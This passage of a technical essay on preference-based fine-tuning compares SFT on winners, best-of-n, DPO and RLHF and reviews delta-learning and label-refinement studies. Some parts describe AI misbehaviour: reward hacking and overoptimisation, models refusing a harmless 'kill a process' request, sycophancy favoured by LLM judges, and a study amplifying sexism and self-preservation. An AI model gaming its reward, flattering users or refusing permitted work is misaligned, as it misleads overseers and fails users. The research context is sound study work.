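| 4 | 34% | 74.2% | 80.0% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 65% | 84.5% | 90.9% | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 96% | 93.7% | 96.8% | 2.06 | 2.43 |

With enough candidates, nearly all the winners are good, but the expert's answer is still missing from every row. The win rate approaches 95%, the score of a model that writes only good answers. The remaining 5 points are lost to ties with the generator's own good answers.

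Increasing n, the number of draws per prompt, has diminishing returns because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI calculates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 draws. In its summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

Best-of-n does, though, achieve close to the highest win rate possible for how far it diverges from the generator. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that the best-of-n distribution is essentially the one RLHF would reach after a particular increasing transformation of the reward, and that this transformation gives the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Even with only two candidates, the winners in the running example have a win rate of 63.5%, while the highest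 that any distribution can reach within 0.146 nats of the generator is 63.8%. Training on these winners has a limited effect because their distribution is so close to the generator's.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) finds that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best win rate that the available samples allow, even with an imperfect reward model, as long as that model mostly agrees with the true ranking of pairs of typical outputs. Using too many candidates increases the risk of reward hacking, in which the selected output scores highly because of an error in the reward model.

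### Other ways to filter

A developer can also decide output by output, as FeedME did with its grade of 7 out of 7. Suppose the developer keeps output y with probability f(y). The training examples then follow the distribution g(y) f(y) divided by the mean of f, and the same algebra as before gives a student that reproduces them a win rate of

0.5 + Cov(f, a) / mean of f.

Covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. Setting f equal to a, which has a mean of 0.5, recovers the result for pairs. Theorem 5.2 in Zhang and Ranganath extends their analysis to filters other than a pairwise win. The covariance shows that a filter raises the win rate only if it tends to keep the outputs that the judge prefers. A filter that removes spelling variants the judge doesn't care about leaves the win rate at 50%, and one that favours outputs the judge dislikes lowers it.

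A pass mark is the easiest case to calculate. If a share w of the generator's outputs pass, and every passing output is better than every failing one, a passing output beats all the failing outputs, which are 1 − w of the total, and on average half of the passing ones. The win rate is therefore 1 − w/2. The KL divergence is log(1/w), as Beirami and colleagues derive for a procedure that draws outputs until one passes.

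In the running example, accepting only good answers gives w = 0.1 and a win rate of 95%, and takes ten draws per accepted answer on average. Taking the best of ten draws gives a win rate of only 84.5%, because in about a third of cases none of the ten is good and best-of-n has to return something worse. With a pass mark, sampling continues until a good answer appears, so some answers take fewer than ten draws and others take more. The pass mark also moves the student further, by 2.3 nats compared with 1.1 for best-of-ten.

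At equal divergence, however, best-of-n does better. Accepting both good and middling answers moves the target about 0.51 nats and gives a win rate of 70%, while taking the best of four moves it about as far and gives 74%. Beirami and colleagues also found in their examples that best-of-n gives more improvement for a given divergence, while the pass mark gives more for a given amount of computing.

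One filter gives SFT the same target as RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates a classical result about rejection sampling. If the developer accepts each output with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is at least as high as any reward, the accepted outputs follow exactly the distribution that RLHF aims for. A developer who wants a large improvement would choose a small β, but then the filter rejects nearly every output. That is why developers use rules such as best-of-n, which keep a fixed share of the samples.

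So the low ceiling comes from the selection rule, not from SFT itself. With enough samples and a good enough score, the same loss can train a model toward much better outputs. A dataset of existing pairs doesn't allow this, because its collectors fixed n at 2 when they showed the judge two outputs.

### What the loss measures

Zhang and Ranganath judge all these methods by win rate because, as they prove, some form of win rate is the only evaluation of a model that respects both the preferences recorded in the comparison data and how common each output is. They then examine whether each training method's objective is really about win rate.

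A method has win rate-correspondence if improving its objective means improving the win rate, or the win rate computed after applying an increasing function to each preference probability. A method has win rate-consistency if its solution can reach the highest possible win rate over a given competitor as the developer weakens the regularisation, the penalty that keeps the student near its starting point. RLHF has both properties, and SFT on winners has neither. DPO lacks correspondence, so its loss can fall without the win rate rising.

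In the running example, the student with the lower SFT loss on the winners also has the lower win rate. One student is an untrained copy of the generator, and the other writes good answers 60% of the time, middling ones 30% and bad ones 10%. When only the grade of each answer counts, the copy has an average loss of 1.03 and a win rate of 50%, while the other student has a loss of 1.25 and a win rate of 78.5%. Since 65% of the winners are middling, the loss penalises a student for writing too few middling answers. A developer who chose between the two by their loss on held-out winners would keep the worse model.

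SFT on the winners of pairs is not consistent because its target, the distribution of winners, is fixed. A model that always wrote a good answer would win 95% of its comparisons with the generator. RLHF with a perfect reward model approaches that win rate as β falls to zero, but SFT on the winners stops at 63.5%. A student that starts with a higher win rate falls to 63.5% if it trains on the same data for long enough.

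### The experiment with Pythia

Everything above describes training targets, which trained models may not reach. To test how well the theory describes trained models, Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, the small open model that Rafailov and colleagues had used for Preferred-FT. They took preference data from Anthropic's HH dataset and from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with ranked replies. Using a judge and 100 test prompts, they compared the win rates the theory predicts for each method with those the trained models achieved.

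SFT on winners performed about as well as predicted, but RLHF fell short of its prediction despite having a much better target. RLHF has the best target of the three methods, followed by DPO and then SFT on winners, but the order is reversed for ease of optimisation. Zhang and Ranganath found that success in optimisation predicted a model's performance better than the choices that determine its objective's target.

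The evidence is limited. With one comparison on each of 100 prompts, a measured win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is large compared with the modest gains that SFT on winners can produce. A model of 2.8 billion parameters may also be harder to train with reinforcement learning than a current one, or the algorithms may have improved since. The prediction for SFT was also easier to meet, because its target is so close to the generator.

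A target so close to the generator would also explain why Preferred-FT needed 128 samples to match DPO in the dialogue test by Rafailov and colleagues. The student can produce good answers, but training on winners has made them only a little more common. DPO's lead in that test suggests that easy optimisation does not always make up for a poor target.

Zhang and Ranganath recommend either bringing the simpler methods closer to win rate or making the win-rate methods easier to optimise. For SFT, the first option means a stricter filter, and a developer can use the covariance formula to estimate how much one would help before training anything. The developer can sample several outputs per prompt, have a judge compare them to estimate the average preference for each, and calculate the win rate that each candidate filter would give. The preference estimates could later serve as weights to undo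 the tilt.

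## Relative and absolute quality

An answer's relative quality is how it compares with other answers, and its absolute quality is how well it meets a fixed standard, such as correctness. Comparisons measure relative quality, so an answer with an average preference of 0.95 may still be bad if nearly everything else its generator writes for that prompt is worse. A developer who uses an answer as a demonstration relies on its absolute quality.

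### The constant that comparisons cannot reveal

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that y₁ beats y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards. Suppose we add a number c(x) to the reward of every output for prompt x. The new gap is

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so every comparison on that prompt has the same probability as before. The number can be as large as we like and can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives this proof and warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

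For example, suppose an answer is worth showing to a user if its reward is at least 0. Two answers with rewards of 5 and 4 are both well above that threshold, and two with rewards of −5 and −6 are both well below it. In either case, the better answer wins 73% of the time. A million more comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the gap between the two answers, but no information about whether they are above or below the threshold.

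A trained reward model still gives every output a score, so it has some constant c(x) for each prompt. Since the loss is the same for every value of c(x), the value depends on the network's initial weights and on how the network generalises between prompts. One of the ranking rules in Lambert's account of rejection sampling keeps the highest-scoring completions across all prompts, which may favour some prompts just because their constants are high. Ranking the completions for each prompt separately avoids this.

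To learn c(x), a developer needs other evidence, such as a unit test, a grade on a fixed scale or a comparison with an answer of known quality. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, includes grades from GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 10. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) uses these grades to separate "baseline desirability" from relative goodness, with cut-offs at 7 and 4. It has a category for pairs in which both responses score below 4, and it reports that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of pairs. If a developer keeps only the labels "chosen" and "rejected", these pairs look like any others.

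### Three standards for a winner

A winner could meet any of these standards:

- It beats the loser.
- It beats the student, meaning that it is better than what the student usually writes for the prompt.
- It matches an expert, meaning that it is at least as good as what an expert would write.

The judge assessed only whether the winner was better than the loser. Whether the winner is also better than what the student model would produce depends on which student the developer is training, so the same file of winners can improve one model and damage another.

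No winner in the running example matches the expert, but some beat the student, meaning that they would win more than half their comparisons with the student's outputs. If the student is the generator itself, good and middling answers both beat it, and they make up 84% of the winners. The stronger student from the earlier comparison of losses gives 60% good answers, 30% middling and 10% bad. A middling answer would win only 25% of its comparisons with this student's outputs, so only the good answers beat it, and they make up 19% of the winners.

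Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. One candidate sets up the multiplication properly but makes a mistake when adding and gives 398. The other adds the two numbers and gives 41. A sensible judge prefers 398, but it is worse than an expert's answer, and better than the student's own only if the student is very bad at arithmetic. SFT would make the student more likely to write 398, while DPO would make 398 more likely relative to 41, which might correctly teach the student to multiply.

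Judges may also struggle to rank two bad outputs. In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025), a study of computer-made 3D reconstructions, human raters tended to rank all solutions below some quality threshold as equal. If people do the same with text, the winner of a very bad pair may be no better than the loser. In *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), Yao, Ding and colleagues asked language models to choose between two wrong answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4o kept its choice in 60% of cases, Llama 3 8B in 29% and GPT-3.5 in 13%. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50%. Current models are probably better judges, but the difficulty also depends on the pair, since two answers that are about equally wrong are harder to rank.

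Suppose a user asks how to kill a process on a Linux server, and both candidates refuse because of the word "kill". The judge prefers the polite refusal to the curt one, but both are worse than what an expert or most students would write, which is the command. Now suppose the user asks how to kill a neighbour without getting caught, and the generator writes the same two refusals. The judge again prefers the polite one, but this time it is roughly what an expert would write.

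The winner, the loser and the label can be identical for a harmless request and a dangerous one. Only c(x) differs. It is low for the harmless request and high for the dangerous one. SFT on the harmless case teaches the student to refuse harmless requests. DPO doesn't directly teach it to help either, because the helpful answer isn't in the pair.

### Training on the gap between weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that weak answers can improve a strong model through preference training, but not through SFT. They hypothesize that in some natural pairs, the winner is no better than what the student can already produce, so SFT on it hurts or at best does nothing, yet preference training on the pair improves the student beyond the winner's own quality. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the winner and the loser.

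Geng and colleagues first tested this on UltraFeedback-Weak, a filtered version of UltraFeedback. They removed every response from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The remaining responses came from 14 models, the best of them rated 1091. The students were two Llama 3 models, rated 1103 and 1176, that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Each pair in the dataset matched the response GPT-4 had scored highest (the winner) with a lower-scoring one (the loser). They then trained each student in two ways and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks.

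| Student | Before training | After SFT on the winners | After DPO on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The larger student lost 7.8 points by imitating the winners. Most of the loss was in instruction following, where its IFEval score fell from 78.2 to 59.9, while its coding score barely moved. DPO gained only 0.6 points, and coding and general reasoning got slightly worse. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that SFT on these winners hurts than that DPO on them helps.

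The winners also came from other models, so their unfamiliar style, as well as their low quality, may have hurt the student's performance. A second experiment avoided this problem by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses to 50,000 prompts, one per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. The training examples were therefore exactly as good as the student's own output. The student's average score fell from 63.9 to 62.7, which Geng and colleagues think may be due to overfitting. DPO with the same responses labeled as preferred over those of the smaller Llama model raised the original average to 64.3, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but their order matches the hypothesis.

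### Three bold sections against two

In the clearest test, Geng and colleagues defined a better response as one with more bold section headings, which a program can count. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of sections, checked the number automatically, and then trained the same model on 16,384 examples. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 sections on average when a prompt asked for bold sections.

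| Training | Sections in the winner | Sections in the loser | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three sections lowered the number of sections the model wrote toward three. DPO that preferred three sections to two raised the number, although both responses had fewer sections than the model already wrote. In the two controls, reversing the preference cut the number to 1.1, and removing the difference between the responses left it about where it started, so the direction of the preference caused the change.

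The figure of 81.1 also shows how badly DPO can overshoot. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the trained model turns nearly every word into a bold heading. This is a success by their definition of quality, even though it fails anyone trying to read the answer. A preference for three sections over two is equally consistent with a judge who always wants more and one who thinks three is ideal, so the pairs show which direction to move in but not where to stop. SFT on the winners does set a stopping point, because the model is trained to match them, although the model trained on nine sections went well past that number for reasons that Geng and colleagues don't explain.

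### How good the winners have to be

Geng and colleagues next tried to replace the expensive preference dataset used to train Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That dataset contained responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, ranked by GPT-4o. They took the version of Tülu 3 that had completed SFT but not DPO and trained it to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed that the larger model's response was better, so they didn't use a judge to rank the pairs. GPT-4o agreed with this assumption 80.5% of the time.

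The student's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 when it was trained on the original dataset. The 3B model that generated the winners scored only 57.5. Even winners from the 1.5B model, which scored 45.8, raised the student to 59.3 when the losers came from a 0.5B model.

To find out how much the winner's quality matters, they made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, again treating the larger model's response as the winner. SFT helped only when the winners came from a model stronger than the student, and it helped more when that model was stronger.

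DPO had a much lower threshold. A winner only had to be nearly as good as the student's own output, and better winners brought little further gain. Winners from the 1.5B model still helped, but less than the gap between winner and loser would predict, probably because that model was so much weaker than the student. Otherwise, the gap was the best predictor of improvement. Results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. DPO on winners from the 3B model gave a larger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model, though Tülu 3 had already been through SFT on strong data and may have had little left to learn from more SFT.

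The student got worse when it learned to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B models. During this training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid responses much better than its own.

A model that is better on average can still be worse in some respect, and the student may learn that weakness too. After training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, Tülu 3's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because training on the original dataset also lowered the score, to 79.1. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the prompts that the datasets share.

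### Why a gap can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a random vector in d dimensions, and its true label depends on which side of a plane it falls. The vector θ* perpendicular to that plane represents a perfect classifier. Every other model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*. The cosine of that angle, α, is higher for more accurate models.

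Two teachers label each input. The student, whose cosine is α₀, learns to raise the probability of the stronger teacher's label and lower the probability of the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so only their disagreements move the student. On average it moves in the direction

v = θ_strong − θ_weak,

where both teacher vectors have length 1. The part of v that points toward θ* has size α_strong − α_weak, which is positive however bad the two teachers are. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. Training helps at first if

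(α_strong − α_weak)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ s,

where s measures how far those errors line up with the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so s is usually close to zero. In their example, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular to one another, a short calculation shows that the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. After that the teachers' errors accumulate, and with unlimited training the student's accuracy falls to 57%, below that of either teacher. So even in this idealised setting the developer has to stop training early, as the bold headings also suggest. The language models gained more than 0.2 points, perhaps because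 two models from one family make many of the same errors. Errors that the teachers share cancel out of v and leave a cleaner signal.

### Follow-ups on reasoning models

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, repeated the comparison with models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on math problems. SFT on solutions from s1-7B, a weaker model, made Nemotron-8B worse. DPO that preferred those solutions to ones from the even weaker s1-3B improved it about as much as DPO on pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. In the DeepSeek-R1 pairs, a checker had confirmed that the preferred solution was right and the rejected one wrong.

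They also trained the student on each combination of right and wrong answers, including pairs of two wrong ones, using 3,500 problems and solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model. Training the student to prefer right solutions to wrong ones raised its mathematics score from about 71.1% to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one wrong solution to another raised the score to 71.9%. Pairs of two wrong answers can therefore be useful for training, though they were the least useful kind here.

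Oddly, training the student to prefer wrong solutions to right ones also improved it. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But if the student improves even when the labels are reversed, some of the improvement may not depend on which solution is better. The result also fits poorly with the experiments by Geng and colleagues, in which reversing the labels made the student worse.

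Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, found larger gains. Qwen3-8B rose from 72.5 to 77.2 on four reasoning benchmarks after DPO on pairs from two smaller DeepSeek-R1 models. On a search task, SFT on the winners alone left the student worse than before training. When they checked their pairs against reference answers, only 18% to 24% had one right answer and one wrong one, and in most of the others both were wrong. A developer who reused those winners as demonstrations would mostly teach the student wrong answers.

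A quality gap between paired responses does not always improve the student. One pair of search models lowered the student's score by 1.3 points, even though both came from the same family. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on response pairs from one larger and one smaller model. Across several such pairings, its average score fell by 0.14 points, whereas the original dataset, which used responses from many models and an AI judge, raised it by 4.80 points. Curci and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in style between the two generators, which let the student distinguish preferred from rejected responses without learning what makes an answer good. Geng and colleagues had matched the original dataset's results on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so the outcome seems to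 depend on the student and the pair of generators.

### Replacing flawed demonstrations

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, found that when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable, comparisons are better used for choosing demonstrations than for DPO, although the points above suggest the opposite.

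A small language model was used to imitate unreliable people. One copy was trained to write demonstrations and another to judge which of two answers was better, and both made many mistakes. A larger pretrained model was then trained on the demonstrations by SFT. It did better than the small model that wrote them, but much worse than if it had been trained on correct answers.

Iterative Label Refinement uses this advantage to improve the training data. Each round has five steps:

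1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train a separate model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it didn't see, so that it can't simply repeat the mistakes it memorised.
4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. No more than 15% of the demonstrations can change in one round, with priority for the judge's most confident choices.
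5. Train a new model on the updated data, starting again from the pretrained model.

This is SFT on preferred outputs, but with an important difference in the alternatives they were preferred over. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
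| Iterative Label Refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

Refinement also beat DPO with a larger pair of models on the same problems, on writing database queries and on following instructions safely. Ye and colleagues blame DPO's decline on overoptimisation, in which the student gets better at satisfying the judge while its real performance falls. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented this, but kept the student from unlearning the errors it had picked up during SFT. When they replaced the unreliable judge with one that always chose correctly, DPO did improve the student.

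They then repeated the test with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement again did better over two rounds. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, had described an unmapped forest, and another worker replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine learning method. Workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for just over 20% of the prompts, so most of the human demonstrations stayed.

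### When imitating winners helps

The experiments agree once we look at the quality of the winners, the student and the data that the winners replace.

| | UltraFeedback-Weak | Iterative Label Refinement on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start of SFT | A finished chat model | A pretrained model |
| Source of the winners | Models weaker than the student | A model trained on the flawed demonstrations |
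| What the winners replace | Nothing | Demonstrations that lost to them |
| Judge | GPT-4 | A classifier built from the 2B model |
| SFT on winners | Average fell by 7.8 points | Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 38.5% by round 3 |
| DPO | Average rose by 0.6 points | Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 34.1% by round 4 |

In refinement, the student would otherwise have imitated the losing text. The developer has to choose one of the two texts as a training example, so knowing which is better is enough, even if neither is good. On UltraFeedback-Weak, the alternative to imitating the winner was to leave a stronger student unchanged, and the comparisons did not include that option.

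Even in refinement, the quality of the existing data matters. Suppose a demonstration is right with probability d and the model's proposed replacement with probability m, independently. When exactly one of them is right, the judge picks it with probability j. If the developer follows the judge, the share of correct demonstrations changes by

j m(1 − d) − (1 − j) d(1 − m).

Ye and colleagues say that the data will improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. The formula gives the same threshold when d and m are equal. If demonstrations are right 30% of the time and proposals 36%, the data will improve even if the judge is right only 44% of the time. But if experts wrote the demonstrations and got 95% right, while the model gets 60% right, the judge has to be right 93% of the time for the replacements to do more good than harm.

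Factors other than correctness also matter. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with model outputs without using a judge, performance fell on every task, even though by the arithmetic above this should help whenever the model is more accurate than the data. They suggest the cause is model collapse, the degradation that can follow when models train on uncurated model outputs.

The preferred responses in HH-RLHF came from 2022 models. Imitating them might improve a pretrained model that has never learned to hold a conversation, but it would probably make a current chat model worse.

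## Traits the winners inherit from the model that wrote them

SFT trains the student on every token of a winning answer, including the many that had nothing to do with why it won. An answer may win because it is more accurate, but the student also learns to imitate its length, layout, recurring phrases and any opinion it expresses. How common such a trait becomes depends partly on the judge and partly on how often the generator produces it.

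### Shared, ignored and favoured traits

A trait here is any property that an output either has or lacks. It is shared if every candidate has it, ignored if only some candidates have it and it doesn't affect which one wins, and favoured if outputs with it usually beat outputs without it. If a trait makes outputs lose, then lacking it is a favoured trait.

Suppose a generator opens every answer with a compliment, uses British spelling in half its answers and includes a bulleted list in half. Spelling doesn't affect the judge's choices, but an answer with a list beats one without 60% of the time. A developer then trains a different model on the winners. Before this training, that model did each of these things in 20% of its answers.

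| Trait | Student before training | Generator | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening compliment (shared) | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| British spelling (ignored) | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Bulleted list (favoured) | 20% | 50% | 55% |

Every candidate contained a compliment, so the comparisons can't show whether the judge hates them. The student picks up British spelling at the generator's rate. Even for lists, the generator's habits account for 30 points of the 35-point rise in the student's rate, and the judge's choices account for only 5. If the student is the generator, compliments and British spelling stay at the same rates and only lists become more common.

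### How fast a favoured trait spreads

Let p be the frequency of a trait among the generator's outputs for a prompt, and w the probability that an output with the trait beats one without it. Both candidates have the trait with probability p², and then the winner must have it too. Exactly one has it with probability 2p(1 − p), and that one wins with probability w. The frequency among winners is therefore

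p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p(1 + (2w − 1)(1 − p)).

This applies the earlier distribution of winners to a group of outputs instead of a single one. The change in one round is (2w − 1)p(1 − p), which is zero when every output has the trait (p = 1) or when the trait doesn't affect which output wins (w = 0.5), and largest when half the outputs have the trait.

For one round, the formula assumes only independent draws from one generator. Applying it repeatedly with the same w requires two more assumptions. First, when both candidates in a pair have the trait or both lack it, each must be equally likely to win, so that selection for other qualities doesn't change w. Second, the student must copy the winners exactly before it writes the next round's candidates. With p = 0.5 and w = 0.6, five rounds then give frequencies of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.69 and 0.74, and the trait passes 0.9 in the eleventh round.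 A rare trait is easier to miss because it stays rare for longer. With the same w, a trait that starts at 1% more than doubles in five rounds but still reaches only about 2.5%.

As with the win rate, only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. If a generator uses code blocks for every programming question and never for anything else, no judge can make code blocks more common by choosing among its answers.

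### Judges' taste for length and layout

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports values of w from real preference data. In 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection used to train many open reward models, people chose the answer with list-style formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time. If each trait initially appeared in half of a generator's answers, five rounds at these rates would raise the share with lists to 84% and the share with jargon to 61%.

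Those answers differed in other ways too, so the figures don't show that people wanted lists for their own sake. To isolate each trait, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Preference models favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The reward models' choices largely matched people's on structure, but much less on jargon and vagueness. The choices of language models acting as judges differed most from people's on length and vagueness. Those judges also chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people chose it about half the time. Over all five features, a strong reward model's choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with the exaggerated feature,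 against −0.12 for people's choices. A developer who replaces human judges with a model to save money may therefore select for a trait that people ignore, or even reverse the direction of selection.

Length is the best-known of these traits, and it is hard to say how much of the preference for it is a mistake. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instruction-answer pairs. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers in 68% of comparisons and those of a model trained on the full dataset in 20%, with the rest tied. In a sample of 50 of those wins, Shen found 33 in which both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen thought the detail made those answers more helpful. In another four, the worse answer won because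 it was more detailed.

The model trained on long answers also scored better on benchmarks that don't require long text, averaging 49.9 against 46.2, so it had improved in more than length. Shen also told GPT-4 to ignore length and found that 94% of its verdicts stayed the same. Shen takes this as evidence that length did not influence the judge, but a judge that did not follow the instruction would have produced the same result.

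### Traits that accompany quality

A judge can spread a trait it dislikes if the generator's better answers tend to have that trait. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to demonstrate this in *Alignment Tampering*. The mechanism doesn't require the model to intend anything or know it is in training, despite the paper's title.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, in roughly equal numbers. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became the winner and loser of a pair. Given two answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet in 41.21% of the pairs only the winner contained the word, and in 0.12% only the loser did. When people ranked the answers instead, the figures were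 36.05% and 1.31%.

Optimizing for these preferences made "AI" more common in answers. With PPO and DPO, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19.4% to 100%. With best-of-n, which leaves the model unchanged, it rose from 20% for a single sample to 60% for the best of 16. In a version without the trigger phrase, it rose from 45.4% for one sample to 65.0% for the best of two and 97.2% for the best of 16. Under the update formula, the increase from one sample to two implies that answers with "AI" beat answers without it about 90% of the time, assuming the model used the word equally often on every prompt.

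Hahm and colleagues did not run SFT on the selected answers, but a developer doing rejection sampling would use the best of 16 as a demonstration. A student that copied those answers faithfully would use the word just as often.

The effect comes from the link between the trait and quality. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better, best-of-16 still raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%, and when they were no better, the share did not rise. Replacing the reward model didn't help. Four outside reward models preferred answers without the word, but they also picked more answers with it because they were correctly choosing the better answer each time. The same method amplified nine other traits, including promotion of Nike and Tesla, sexism and a concern for self-preservation.

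Hahm and colleagues created the link on purpose and leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. But they cite earlier work in which reward models trained on truthfulness data also showed a political bias.

One of their attempted remedies was to collect new comparisons from the trained model and add them to the old ones. By then nearly every answer contained "AI", so in most new pairs both the winner and the loser had this favoured trait. The new comparisons therefore held almost no information about whether the trait was a good idea.

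### Pools with several generators

When several models write the candidates, the strongest model's habits can look like reasons for winning. Suppose generator A uses headings in 80% of its answers and generator B in 20%. Each writes one candidate per prompt, and A wins 80% of the time because it is more accurate. Headings don't affect the judge's choice. Half of all candidates have them, but 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the winners do. In pairs where only one answer has headings, that answer wins 76% of the time, so the judge appears to prefer headings. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, which model wrote the answer, affects both the trait and the result.

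Curci and colleagues give a formula for the extreme case in which one model writes every winner and another writes every loser. If the two models show a trait at rates p₁ and p₂, someone who guesses the winner from that trait alone is right with probability

½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|.

In the headings example that would be 80%. More data doesn't help, because it doesn't change the gap between the two rates. The overall rates can also hide the problem. If A uses more headings than B in mathematics and fewer in essays, the two gaps may cancel across the dataset while headings still predict the winner within each subject.

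One study paired answers from real models and always labelled the larger model's answer as the winner. The winner was the longer answer in 81–87% of pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families, compared with 55% in a dataset in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. Winners from the OLMo 2 family did not tend to be longer, but their formatting distinguished them from the losers. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text and hash marks ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one pair of OLMo 2 models, and 100% of the time for another pair of models.

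Drawing the answers from nine models weakened the link between which model wrote an answer and how the answer was labeled. It also raised the average score of three of the four students tested, though by much less than the judged dataset did. All these students were trained with DPO. A student trained with SFT would take on more of the style of whichever model won most often.

Confounding can also reach the winners through a reward model. According to *Llama 2*, the human comparisons used to train Meta's reward models were between outputs from two different model variants. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models give an output a higher score when one particular language model assigns it an unusually high probability compared with other models. It finds this sensitivity in leading reward models and an older one, and warns that they may be rewarding a familiar style instead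 of quality. If so, best-of-n with such a reward model would favor outputs that resemble those of the models that dominated its training data, even when a single generator writes all the candidates.

### Learning from a larger model, or an earlier one

Meta trained its smaller Llama 2 chat models on the largest model's winners, so they were like the student in the table of compliments and lists. They could pick up any habit of the large model, whether or not it affected the reward model's scores. Meta trained them this way to pass on the large model's abilities, and *Llama 2* leaves the effects of this step to future work.

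The large model itself also regressed at some skills. For example, its third version was worse than earlier ones at writing poems that rhyme. The developers found this by reading outputs, and they relate it to forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. To remedy this, they widened the pool to include samples from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this brought considerable improvement and dealt with the lost skills, but gives no figures.

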